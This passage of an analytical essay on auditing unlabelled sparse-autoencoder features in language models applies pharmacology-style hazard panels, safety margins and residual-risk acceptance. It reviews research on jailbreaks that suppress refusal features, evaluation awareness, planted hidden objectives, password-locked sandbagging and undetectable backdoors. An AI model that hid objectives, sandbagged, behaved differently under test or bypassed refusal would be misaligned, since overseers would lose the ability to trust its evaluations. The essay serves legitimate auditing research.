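Some tools measure that distance automatically. *reward-lens* (2026) describes a software library for studying reward models, the networks that score another model's answers during training. For each component, it fits a bell curve to the natural activity and calculates

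D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

where a is the forced activity, μ is the natural average and Σ describes the natural spread. By default it flags any state with D above 2. The cut-off would need adjusting for large components. If it applied directly to the 2,304 numbers that make up one layer's activity in Gemma-2-2B, it would flag natural states too, because their typical distance would be about √2,304, or 48.

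An auditor could also limit steering to levels seen in the survey. That makes a false alarm less likely, but the harm may occur only at a level the survey never reached.

### Finite inputs, but too many of them

The proofs that no program can check every program do not strictly apply here. They concern programs that may run forever on inputs of any length. A language model accepts a limited number of tokens and does a fixed amount of calculation for each. In principle, an auditor could list every possible input, run them all, and find out whether a feature ever contributes to a given output. (If the model can use outside tools and unlimited storage, the whole system can run any program, and the old proofs apply again.)

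In practice, the list of possible prompts is far too long to test. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 different prompts of 100 tokens, and current models accept much longer ones. Analyzing the network without running it leads to the same growth in cases that defeats multipath tools, because many units are either on or off and each additional one can double the number of cases. Grant and colleagues call it "infeasible in practice" to check a forced state in every context. Cryptographers have also described ways to plant a backdoor in a network that, under standard assumptions, no efficient test can detect.

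An auditor therefore has to sample, as a malware analyst does.

### Safety features that go quiet

A survey can also mislead when harm occurs because a feature does not activate. Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, studied features that help a model refuse harmful requests. They ran 86,157 prompts through each of five open models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters. Another language model sorted the responses into benign exchanges, refusals and successful jailbreaks. The features came from transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict the output of one component of a layer from its input.

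For each model, Swain and Dutta picked 50 features that were consistently more active on refused prompts than on benign ones. They set each feature to zero on refused prompts where it had been active. Depending on the model, zeroing turned at least one refusal into compliance for 78% to 100% of the features. One flip is a low threshold, but zeroing the strongest feature flipped 82.5% of the refusals on which they tested it.

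Swain and Dutta next looked at real jailbreaks of three of the models, in which an attacking model rewrote refused requests, for example as fiction, until the target complied. They report on ten features per model, and 20 of the 30 were less active on the successful version than on the original. The activity of one feature in Qwen3-8B fell from 44.1 to 19.9. In 19 of the 20 cases, other active features also suppressed the feature more strongly than before. They calculated this suppression by multiplying each active feature's activity by the strength of its negative influence and summing the products.

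To test whether suppression was enough to cause compliance, they left the refused prompts unchanged and multiplied the activity of the suppressing features by eight. The safety features' activity fell by 42% on average, and the model complied with 29% of the prompts it had refused. When they did the same to random active features from the same layers, it complied with only 5%. The features' activity was forced here too, so the result doesn't prove that jailbreaks work this way, but the comparison with random features makes general damage to the model an unlikely explanation.

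An auditor who looked only at the most active features during such a jailbreak might see features for storytelling and nothing alarming. Low activity on harmful inputs therefore doesn't show that an unnamed feature is harmless. The method can also distinguish a feature that the input doesn't drive from one that the input drives but other features suppress, a kind of distinction that a sandbox trace often can't provide.

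This kind of testing still depends on somebody knowing what to look for. Swain and Dutta found their features by comparing refused prompts with benign ones, so a feature that protects against a harm outside their categories would not have stood out. They would also have missed a feature that other features always suppress, because a feature had to be active on some refused prompts to be found. For Qwen3-8B, the search began with the 35,831 features, out of about 5.9 million, that had been active on at least one prompt.

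Their ranking score also has a flaw. It multiplies how strongly the input drives a feature, how strongly other features suppress it, and the share of refusals that flip when the feature is removed. The first two numbers are measured relative to the average, so below-average values are negative, and two negatives multiply to a positive. A feature with little drive and little suppression can therefore score well, although Swain and Dutta say that only features high on all three do.

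Restoring one suppressed feature to its earlier level rarely brought the refusal back, which suggests that refusal depends on several features together. This is a problem for ablation in general, because if either of two features is enough to produce a refusal, removing only one won't stop it. An auditor who tested them one at a time could wrongly call both irrelevant.

### Can a feature hide?

A feature can be suppressed, but it cannot conceal itself. It is a direction that researchers pick out of the network's activity, and a fixed formula determines its value from the input. The network may still be able to recognise a test, and training could make other features depend on that recognition. Similarly, a malicious block of code does not check for a sandbox itself, but another part of the program may do so and control whether the block runs.

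Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) write in *EvalDetectBench* that the most advanced models can often do this, and they offer a benchmark that measures both how well a model recognises tests and how easy a given test is to recognise. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in their work on training models not to scheme. If training makes a model both behave better in tests and recognise them more often, the tests alone can't show how much of the improvement will carry over outside them.

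The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they are aware of being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from voicing this awareness, after which it was more likely to misbehave in some scenarios designed to tempt it. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on what they did. A model may also recognise a test without saying so, so *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares what six open models represent internally about being tested with what they say about it.

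*A Calibrated Instrument* also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated. This is equivalent to an "undetermined" verdict on a file, and more honest than reporting a clean result.

An activation survey should therefore include records of real use, since the network may process all prompts written in a laboratory as tests. Auditors can also search for directions that separate tests from real use and repeat the survey with those directions turned down. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then changed its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. They knew the difference existed because they had trained the model to have it. An auditor has to find the relevant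 direction first, and turning it down may again force the network into an unnatural state.

A feature could also become misleading if developers use it as a training target. If they penalise a network whenever a suspicious feature is active, the network may learn to do the same calculation along other directions. The feature would then stay inactive in every survey even though the behaviour continued.

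### Auditing games

To learn how often such tests catch a real problem, researchers plant problems in models and ask other people or AI agents to find them. In March 2025, Marks and colleagues ran one of these auditing games with a model they had trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the objective. With so few teams, we can be 95% confident only that the success rate for such teams is above about 25%.

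People can't repeat a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used AI agents as auditors. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave them 56 models. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, which could chat with the target and sometimes had an extra tool. It finished by making ten guesses, and the researchers counted the audit as a success if any guess was right.

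The table shows three of their set-ups. The last column uses Bayes' rule. It assumes that there was a 50% chance before the audit that the model hid a behaviour, and that the agent never accuses a clean model.

| Tools | Planted behaviour found | Chance that a model still hides one after a failed audit |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% | 39% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% | 44% |
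| Chat and automatically generated texts for the model to continue | 58.0% | 30% |

Even with the best set-up, a suspicious model still has a substantial chance of having a hidden behaviour, and the assumption about false positives is generous. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the experiment could not measure how often the agent would flag a model without one.

The steering result is a practical example of the problem with forced states. Models steered towards honesty often falsely confessed to misbehaviour, and the agent wasted effort on these false leads.

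Sparse autoencoders helped in some cases but little overall. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. On one version, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance and criticism of government. With each of two tools that did not look inside the model, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs. On a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of programming problems. This was a relevant clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding.

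Both clues came from labeled features. The researchers had another language model check whether the features active at each point shared a theme, and they discarded points without one as probable noise. This made the output easier for the agent to use, but it would also tend to remove unnamed features, so we can conclude little from the result about whether such features could have helped.

Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that this kind of narrow training changes a small, readable part of a network, while a problem that emerged during ordinary training might be more spread out. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether gains from interpretability tools on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones. However, a stronger auditing agent than Haiku 4.5 would probably exceed the success rates above.

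*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which the auditors also had to recognise harmless models. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability, for instance to hide a dangerous skill. One team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, performed badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were benign but had odd habits, such as using double negatives, meant to confuse the auditors. The second team had 160 person-hours to examine the models without training them. It identified one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly accused all three benign models. When the rules allowed training, the team judged two of the five models correctly.

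The team did not use sparse autoencoders during the game. Taylor and colleagues tried them afterwards on Cedar and Oak, when they already knew the answers. Some of the most active features were labelled as being about hedging, refusal and programming errors, which might have raised suspicion. A feature labelled as acknowledging possible mistakes was more active in Cedar on the tests than in ordinary conversation, but it was not among the most active features, and its strength was only weakly related to the amount of sandbagging. The original, honest Llama model would also have looked suspicious, because its most active feature on the tests was labelled as being about refusing unethical requests, although the model had refused none. The researchers remain divided on whether autoencoders would have helped the team.

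Another comparison in that study could work for an unnamed feature, because it doesn't require a label. Cedar performed normally with the password, so the researchers could look for features whose activity changed when they supplied it. However, the auditing team had no password, and an auditor of a real model wouldn't know whether one existed.

The best method in the game was to train a model on one correct answer to a test, which restored the sandbaggers' full performance on that test without using features. It also improved some benign models, so it worked better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. An auditor who needs to know what a model can do may not need to determine whether it was sandbagging.

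### Can behavioural tests support the claims now required?

Seth and Sankarapu (May 2026) reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* argues that testing a model's outputs can't support some of the claims that regulators now want. They accept behavioural tests for limited claims, such as those about bias or whether a model has a certain skill. They object to using the tests for claims of absence, such as that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that hides an objective during every test produces the same record as a model that has none.

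The logic holds for a model that hides perfectly, but imperfect hiding leaves traces. Most of the AuditBench models rarely confessed, yet the agent reliably found flattery and self-promotion through ordinary chat, because those behaviours appeared in everyday answers. "Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur", a January 2026 post on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, limits its claim to overt sabotage, but that is still worth ruling out. Behavioural tests can reduce the risk from clumsy hiding but leave the risk from skilled hiding roughly unchanged.

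Defenders of behavioural tests point to aviation and medical devices, where regulators accept a structured argument based on test results. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers know how aircraft fail, and that physics limits the conditions an aircraft will meet. Nobody can yet describe an AI model's operating conditions in the same way. Their reply is convincing for hidden objectives, but it applies less when a developer restricts a model to a narrow task.

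They want developers to add evidence from inside the model. A developer would support a claim about a behaviour, such as refusing to help with biological weapons, with three results that an outside verifier could reproduce:

- a probe that detects from the network's activity when a request involves the behaviour
- an experiment that identifies components the behaviour depends on
- a comparison showing that the relevant structure appeared during safety training

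Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection is that this approach could replace one kind of weak evidence with another that only looks more scientific. A probe may give the right answers without detecting what the network actually uses. They answer that three independent methods are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. This is reasonable, but the methods may be less independent than they seem, since all three use examples labelled according to the same idea of the behaviour. In AuditBench, tools that used the model's internals did worse than the best tools that did not, which is another reason for caution.

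Seth and Sankarapu say they would change their minds if evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without looking inside the model, or if trials showed that the internal evidence was no better than good behavioural tests at separating aligned models from skilfully misaligned ones. They allow two to three years for both questions.

The proposal doesn't directly help with an unnamed feature, because all three kinds of evidence start from a behaviour that someone can define. An auditor could run the second experiment in reverse, removing the feature and looking for changes in behaviour, but would then have to recognise any harm in the model's outputs.

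## Do hazard panels and exposure thresholds carry over to unnamed features?

An auditor who changes an unnamed feature and watches the output still has to recognise harm when it appears. Pharmacologists handle this by testing each compound on a fixed list of proteins linked to side effects. An auditor could build a similar feature panel, without naming the feature, by steering it at several strengths and running the same set of hazard tests at each. The panel and the margin described below are proposals by analogy with drug testing, not established practice, but researchers have published most of the component methods.

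### Running a panel on one feature

In *SteeringSafety*, the closest thing to a panel, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steered three small open models towards one aim at a time, such as fewer refusals or fewer hallucinations. They then tested the models on 18 datasets covering nine areas, including bias, flattery and moral judgement. Steering against refusals worsened results on commonsense morality by up to 26%. Steering against hallucinations shifted political answers 25% to the right in one model and 28% to the left in another.

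The side-effect score was the square root of the average squared change across the tests. That works for comparing steering methods, but it could hide a large drop on a single test. If one of 16 tests falls by 40 points and the rest don't move, the score is only 10 points. A panel meant to clear a feature should also report its worst result.

Siu and colleagues computed their steering directions from examples of known behaviours. For a feature panel, the auditor would instead steer with the unnamed feature's direction and add controls.

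A positive control is a feature already known to be harmful. If the panel finds nothing when the auditor steers several of these, finding nothing for an unnamed feature is no evidence of safety. One source of candidates is the method of Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, which they applied to a reward model. For each feature, they compared its total activity on preferred answers (h⁺) and on rejected answers (h⁻) in safety data:

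s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

The constant C stops a barely active feature from getting an extreme score. Shi and colleagues asked GPT-4o what the top features were about only after ranking all the features by the size of s. The top-ranked feature of the 16,384 responded to content that promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory themes. Shi and colleagues used the features to select training data, so an auditor would still have to show that steering such a feature causes harm.

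The panel also needs negative controls, because steering can do damage in almost any direction. *The Rogue Scalpel* reports that steering in a random direction made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, and that benign autoencoder features had a comparable effect. In *CorrSteer* (2025), steering with random features cut a model's score on a multiple-choice knowledge test to 28.66%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that a random feature reduced refusals to nearly zero on both safe and unsafe prompts.

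Part of the damage may come from something that many steering directions share. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) identified the safety-degrading part of three steering vectors, averaged these parts and removed the average from a fourth vector. The fourth vector had raised the success rate of attacks on the model by 10.6 points, and after the removal it raised the rate by 4.7 points.

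A hit should therefore mean that the feature did worse than every random direction tested at the same length. With five random directions, a harmless feature has a one in six chance of coming out worst by luck. With 19, the chance is one in 20, but an auditor who runs 15 independent hazard tests still has a 54% chance of at least one false hit. With 999, the chance of a false hit across the 15 tests falls to about 1.5%. The auditor can reuse the random directions for other features steered at the same strengths.

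Even a genuine hit on a hazard panel doesn't make a feature harmful. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that amplifying refusal features made a model more robust to jailbreaks but lowered its performance on several benchmarks. A panel that included those benchmarks would flag a feature the developer wants to keep.

Running the panel on every feature would take too much compute. Fifteen tests with 100 prompts each at six strengths take 9,000 responses per feature, or about 108 billion for the roughly 12 million live features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary. An auditor therefore needs a way to pick which features to test that takes less compute.

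### Who chooses the hazards?

Siu and colleagues chose which behaviours to steer partly because earlier researchers had studied them and enough data existed. This is sensible for a benchmark, but it favours harms that people already know how to measure. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares earlier test suites and finds that each was incomplete. Its own suite has 15 measures, including fluency, mathematics, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks.

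Neither suite tests what a model does when it can use tools on someone's computer. A feature that made a model plant a bug in an operating system, as Claude Opus 4.6 tried to do in one of Anthropic's audits, could pass both. Drug panels have had similar gaps, since hERG and 5-HT2B were added only after drugs had hurt patients. A protein added to a drug panel stays useful because molecules don't adapt to it, but training a model until it passes a published panel may make that panel less sensitive. An outside body could reduce this problem by choosing a core set of tests and keeping some of them secret.

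Another partial remedy is to look for any broad disturbance, without listing harms first. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, did this for 300 features in each of four models. Duan added one unit of a feature to the model's activity in many different contexts and measured stability and collateral spread. Stability is how similar the change in output was across contexts. Collateral spread is how many of a fixed set of features in a later layer moved by more than 0.05, relative to the size of the change in output.

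Duan then tried to predict both from facts available before steering, such as how crowded the feature's direction is by its neighbours and which features tend to be active alongside it. These predicted better than the feature's frequency or typical strength alone, though the improvement was clear in only three models and weak in Gemma-2-2B. The most useful predictor differed between models, so an auditor would have to refit the screen for each model.

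Such a screen could help an auditor decide which unnamed features to test with the panel first. But it measures how widely a feature's effects spread, so a feature that reliably caused one specific harmful act and affected nothing else would look ideal.

### A trial margin

When a panel does find harm at some strength, the auditor can relate that strength to normal use, much as a pharmacologist calculates a safety margin:

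trial margin = lowest steering strength that produces harm / highest activity seen in use

In an invented example, an unnamed feature's activity never exceeds 8 in a survey of a million tokens of real use. The auditor steers the feature on prompts where it is normally inactive, at strengths of 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80. Harm beyond that of the random controls first appears at 40, so the trial margin is 40 / 8 = 5.

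The margin is imprecise because harm might begin at any strength between 20 and 40, so the true value could be as low as 2.5. Harm may also begin below 20 and go unnoticed. If 10% of responses at strength 20 are harmful, an auditor who collects 20 responses has a 12% chance of seeing no harmful ones. Collecting more responses therefore tends to lower the measured margin.

It is also unclear how large a margin should be. Pharmacologists can check a cut-off against drugs that work in patients, and 28% of the intended effects in the Novartis data had margins above 10. An auditor could do the same with known harmful features. If 59 of them were tested and all had margins below the cut-off, the auditor could be 95% confident that at least 95% of features like them would too.

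The trial margin also fails for features that prevent harm. For a feature that supports refusals, the dangerous level is zero, which is already within its normal range, so the auditor has to test it by ablation. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that researchers should test inducing and suppressing a behaviour separately, because the two need not mirror each other.

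A high margin can also reflect how much disturbance the network tolerates, regardless of the feature. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared a steering direction for a task with other directions of equal length, all much larger than the models' natural changes in activity. In a Llama model, the right direction had an effect of 0.824 on a normalised scale, while the effects of four others ranged from −0.316 to 0.085. In a Qwen model, the right direction scored 0.544, and three related but wrong directions scored between 0.612 and 0.665. An auditor of the Qwen model could therefore get a similar result for many different features.

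### Does harm rise steadily with strength?

A margin makes sense only if harm increases with steering strength in a regular way. The effect on the steered concept itself is roughly regular. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyzed a simplified model mathematically and then tested eleven real ones. As strength increased, the probability that a response expressed the steered concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve, like a drug's effect as its concentration rises.

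The probabilities of individual words behaved differently. As strength increased, most words related to the concept became more likely, then less likely as a few others took over. The peak came at a different strength in each context. A harmful answer that needs particular words might therefore be most likely at a middle strength. At very high strengths, the output no longer depended on the prompt, so the model can't usefully answer a harmful request. A drug laboratory can start with one high concentration and skip the lower ones if nothing happens, but an auditor who tested only a high strength could miss the harm.

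Taimeskhanov and colleagues also found that, when steering is weak, the model's average prediction error rises with the square of the steering strength. Doubling the strength roughly quadruples the added error. Even weak steering adds some error, so an auditor who counts general loss of quality as harm has to choose how much of it to tolerate.

*Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026) found a steady response to steering strength in both emotional states it tested. But at the highest strength, the researchers could read only 72% of the outputs for one state and 77% for the other. A panel that counted unreadable outputs as harmless would make the strongest steering look safer than it is.

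*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites work in which steering towards some concepts had the reverse effect. The language of the prompt can also matter. When Yang and colleagues switched from English prompts to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish ones, the intended effect of steering often persisted, but the side effects tended to get worse. An English-only panel could therefore overstate the margin.

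The dose-response curve also changes when a model moves from chat to agent work, in which it uses tools over many steps. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, compared the two settings using a measure from pharmacology, the strength that gives half the maximal effect. He labels tests that weaken refusals "bypass" and the others "induce". The last column applies his figures to a feature with a trial margin of 5 in chat, assuming that the strength at which harm begins shifts in the same proportion as the half-effect strength.

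| Model and test | Half-effect strength in chat | Half-effect strength as an agent | A chat margin of 5 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, induce | 4.8 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, induce | 17.8 | 17.5 | 4.9 |
| OLMo-2-7B, bypass | 17.9 | 12.4 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, induce | 33.0 | 20.6 | 3.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B, induce | 2,320 | 1,434 | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, bypass | 17.0 | 6.2 | 1.8 |

In most of these tests the model needed less steering as an agent than in chat. The last row has a wide margin of error, and Pinto's checks show that the curve changes shape between settings, so the final column is only a rough guide. His paper is a single-author preprint. Still, an auditor has little reason to apply a margin measured in chat to an agent.

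One of Pinto's tests also shows how a curve can mislead. In OLMo-2-7B, the measured effect in the agent setting rose to 0.995 at strength 30, then fell to about zero at 43 as the output stopped making sense. An auditor who tested only at 43 would have missed the effect. Pinto excluded this test from his conclusions because the curve fitted to the agent data put the half-effect strength at about 37, past the point where the output broke down.

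### How high can the feature go?

The other half of the margin is the highest activity seen in use. In the invented example, a million tokens contained none above 8. By the rule of three, up to three tokens in every million could still exceed 8, or 3,000 a day for a service that processes a billion tokens daily. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the real upper limit is higher. The survey also can't show how far above 8 the activity might go on those tokens.

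A drug company sets the dose, although terfenadine showed that another medicine can raise the amount of a drug in a patient's blood. A model's developer has less control over a feature's activity, because users write the prompts. Someone with access to that activity, or to a similar open model, could use a program to search for prompts that raise it. Anyone who downloads the model can steer the feature to 40 directly, and the margin then offers no protection.

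When the developer runs the model on its own computers, it could cap the feature at 8 by subtracting any excess during every response. Pharmacologists have no equivalent option. The developer would then know the feature's highest activity, at least along that direction. The cap would not prevent the harm if the network could also produce it along a neighbouring direction, and the developer would have to check how the cap affects ordinary answers.

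### "Unidentified A" in a network

The documentation rules for impurities carry over well. A neutral label such as "layer 20, feature 31,407, active on one token in 5,000, highest activity 8, unidentified" is better than a guess such as "formatting", which might discourage anyone from looking again. The auditor would attach a record of failed attempts, listing the label writers tried and their scores, whether the same direction appeared in a second training run, and what steering did.

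The label should also include the feature's direction. A chemist can recognise an unidentified peak in the next batch by its timing, but a new dictionary may number its features differently or divide the activity another way. An auditor who has the direction can look for the closest match in the new dictionary.

The threshold is much harder to carry over. For a degradation product, regulators require identification above a certain amount, and the nearest equivalent for a feature might be its average activity. Suppose feature A is active on one token in 100, at a level of 1, and feature B on one token in a million, at a level of 50. A's average activity is 0.01 and B's is 0.00005. A threshold between these averages would require the auditor to identify A but not B, although B is 50 times as strong when active.

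An impurity is usually spread through a batch, so each patient takes a little. A rare feature may be inactive for almost everyone and strongly active for the few people whose requests trigger it. If the model processed a billion tokens a day, B would be active on a thousand of them, possibly always in the same kind of conversation.

Rare activity is a poor sign of low risk. Swain and Dutta point out that nearly all features are inactive on any given prompt, and that some of the inactive ones matter for safety. In Duan's experiments, how often a feature was active did not predict its side effects well.

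Label-free methods also tend to leave out the rarest features. Duan excluded features that were almost never active. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) compared 2,020 pairs, each made up of a harmful request and the same request inside a jailbreak prompt. They tested whether each feature's activity on the shared words had shifted, correcting for testing 65,000 features or more. On all four models, steering the features that passed gave a better balance of safety and usefulness than similar steering without an autoencoder, and no one had to know what the features meant. But the test leaves out pairs in which a feature doesn't change. If only one feature passed at the usual 5% level, it must have changed in at least 21 pairs, always in the same direction.

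Regulators have a stricter rule for impurities that may be unusually potent, but chemists need outside knowledge to suspect that an impurity is one of them. An auditor can measure something like potency for any feature by adding one unit of it, as Duan did, and recording how much the output changes. Multiplying this change by the feature's highest activity gives a rough estimate of its largest effect in normal use, and auditors could examine features with high estimates first, however rare they are. The estimate depends on the test texts, and Duan used short Wikipedia passages, where a feature that matters only after a particular trigger might hardly affect the output.

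### Reconstruction error as mass balance

Reconstruction error, the part of the network's activity that a dictionary's features leave out, is the counterpart of a chemist's mass balance. An auditor can calculate it exactly for every token, which a chemist cannot do for a tablet. The error is also far larger than the gap in a tablet's mass balance, up to 35% of the variance in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries.

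Features also don't add up the way masses do. Costa and Tolooshams show that the average squared length of the reconstruction is the sum of each feature's own contribution plus an interaction term for every pair:

total = sum of single contributions + 2 × sum of pair interactions

If two features have activities of 3 and 4 and perpendicular directions, the squared length of their sum is 9 + 16 = 25. If the directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, it is 37, and at −0.5 it is 13. Positive and negative interactions can also cancel, so the squared length may look right even when individual interactions are large.

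Engels and colleagues (2024), cited by Duan, found that substantial parts of the error could be predicted from the original activity, so it isn't just noise. Assogba and colleagues add the error back after steering, so that the network loses only what they meant to change. That is the right choice for a panel, since otherwise the auditor would be testing the autoencoder's mistakes along with the feature. But it also leaves the unexplained activity unexamined in every test. An auditor could treat this activity as another unnamed object, record its size on each token, and look closely at texts where it is unusually large.

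### A million small risks

Suppose an auditor did all this and concluded that each unnamed feature had only a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful. If the network has a million such features and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one is harmful is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

If a medicine had ten unidentified impurities, each with a risk of about one in a million, the total risk would be about one in 100,000. A per-item limit that works for ten items can therefore fail for a million. ICH partly recognises this problem by capping the total amount of mutagenic impurities as well as the amount of each.

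To bring the total risk down to 1%, each feature's risk would have to be about one in 100 million. By the rule of three, an auditor relying on past cases alone would need 300 million comparable features, all shown to be harmless, to support that figure.

The assumption that features are independent matters here, and it may well be false. Features could be harmful in groups, for example because the same bad training data produced them. If they came in 10,000 groups of 100, and each group had a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, the chance of any harm would fall to about 1%. But if a group were harmful, all 100 of its features would be. The expected number of harmful features is one with or without grouping.

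A panel run on all million features would help only if it were very sensitive. If it caught half of the harmful ones, the 63% would fall to 39%, and if it caught 99%, the figure would fall to about 1%. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would also flag about 10,000 harmless features, and someone would have to check each one.

### Features that are harmful only together

The tests so far examine each feature alone, but features can together cause harm that none of them causes by itself. Malware analysts face the same problem with blocks of code, which can be clean or malicious depending on the code around them.

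In another invented example, a network gives a harmful answer only when features A and B both exceed 2. If the auditor steers either feature on prompts where the other is inactive, the harmful answer never appears at any strength, so neither feature has a finite trial margin. Yet if both reach 3 on some prompt in real use, the network gives the harmful answer without any steering. This resembles terfenadine's interaction with other medicines.

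Small contributions can also add up. Suppose ten features each have a similarity of 0.1 to some harmful direction, and all ten are active at a level of 5. Each contributes 0.5 along that direction, but together they contribute 5. Researchers have found a shared safety-degrading part in different steering vectors, which suggests this could happen in practice.

In practice, safety behaviour seems to be spread over many features. Assogba and colleagues report that blocking jailbreaks effectively often took tens to hundreds of features together. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) selected features without using labels, based on whether they would move a model away from harmful responses and towards harmless ones. Of the ten features it examined, six had no obvious connection with safety and seemed to affect the surrounding conversation instead. An auditor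 reading those six labels one at a time would probably have seen no reason to test the features.

Nobody can test all combinations. A million features form about 500 billion pairs, before counting groups of three or more. The auditor could start with pairs that are active together in real use. With 300 features active on a token, that is about 45,000 pairs per token, many of which will recur on other tokens. Costa and Tolooshams's measure of interference can help rank these pairs. The auditor would also need to look for rare but strong pairs.

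Testing features in groups would take fewer runs of the panel. An auditor could ablate 1,000 unnamed features at once, run the panel, and split the group only if something changed. A million features would then need 1,000 runs at first. Two effects inside a group could cancel each other, though, and a harmful pair could go unnoticed if its members fell into different groups. The auditor can repeat the test with different random groups, but any given pair has only about a one in 1,000 chance of landing in the same group each time.

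## Who accepts the risk that remains, and on what terms?

No matter how many groups of features an auditor tests, most combinations will stay untested, and somebody has to decide whether to use the network anyway. Risk managers call the risk that remains after testing and safeguards residual risk. For medicines and medical devices, accepting this risk is a formal step, with rules about who decides and when to reconsider the decision.

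### An informed decision

The European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline Q9 (R1) on quality risk management* (2023) defines risk acceptance as "an informed decision to take a particular risk". Clinical Pathways' *ICH Q9(R1) Quality Risk Management Guidance Adopted* notes that the earlier definition also covered passive decisions. Under that definition, a company could accept a risk by leaving it alone. People often accept the risk of unnamed features in this passive way. In Safe-SAIL, for example, a feature that failed the filter for sensitive topics got no label and no verdict, and anyone who uses the model accepts whatever that feature does.

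Under ICH Q9, a team asks what might go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. The team compares the risk with a stated criterion and reduces it if it is too high. People with the competence and authority to decide then accept or refuse the remaining risk, and their decision can be reopened in light of new knowledge. ICH sets no acceptable level of risk and expects decision makers to choose one case by case.

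With an unnamed feature, the team cannot answer the first question, because nobody can say what might go wrong. ICH generally responds to uncertainty by asking for more formality, meaning a more thorough and better documented process, and it does not accept a shortage of resources as an excuse for less. It also allows a company to set a rule once and apply it to every similar case, as with the identification threshold for impurities. An auditor with a million features would need such rules too, so the decision makers' main task would be to accept or refuse the rules.

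Makers of medical devices follow a similar standard, ISO 14971 (*Medical devices*, 2019), which requires them to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify what level of risk is acceptable. The manufacturer also judges whether its device meets the criteria, so a company with a financial interest in the answer makes the first decision.

The standard's rule about total risk is especially relevant to features. *Overall residual risk and the new ISO 14971*, from the British standards body BSI, explains that a manufacturer who has accepted every individual risk must still weigh them together against the device's benefits, because several small risks can add up to a large one. The criterion for accepting the total may differ from the criteria for individual risks. If the total is too high, the manufacturer can add safeguards, change the device or restrict its use, for instance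 by excluding vulnerable patients. If none of that is enough, it has to abandon the device. If it keeps the device, it must tell users about any significant risk that remains.

An AI developer could restrict use in the same way, by offering a model for chat without the tools that let it act on someone's computer. Pinto's experiments suggest that a margin measured in chat may not hold when the model acts as an agent.

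### How rare a harm can 3,000 patients rule out?

Regulators have quantified the evidence they want before approving a new drug. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995) covers drugs taken for more than six months for conditions that are not life-threatening. The last column of the table applies the rule of three, and the last row is for comparison.

| People who have taken the drug | For how long | Highest rate of harm compatible with seeing none |
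|---|---|---|
| 100 | At least one year | 3% |
| 300 to 600 | Six months | 1% to 0.5% |
| About 1,500 in total | Any length, including short trials | 0.2%, or 1 in 500 |
| 3,000 | Not an ICH requirement | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |

ICH does not expect companies to characterise harms before approval if they affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients. A harm that affects 1 in 500 could go unseen in trials of 1,500 people, and it would affect 2,000 of every million people who later take the drug.

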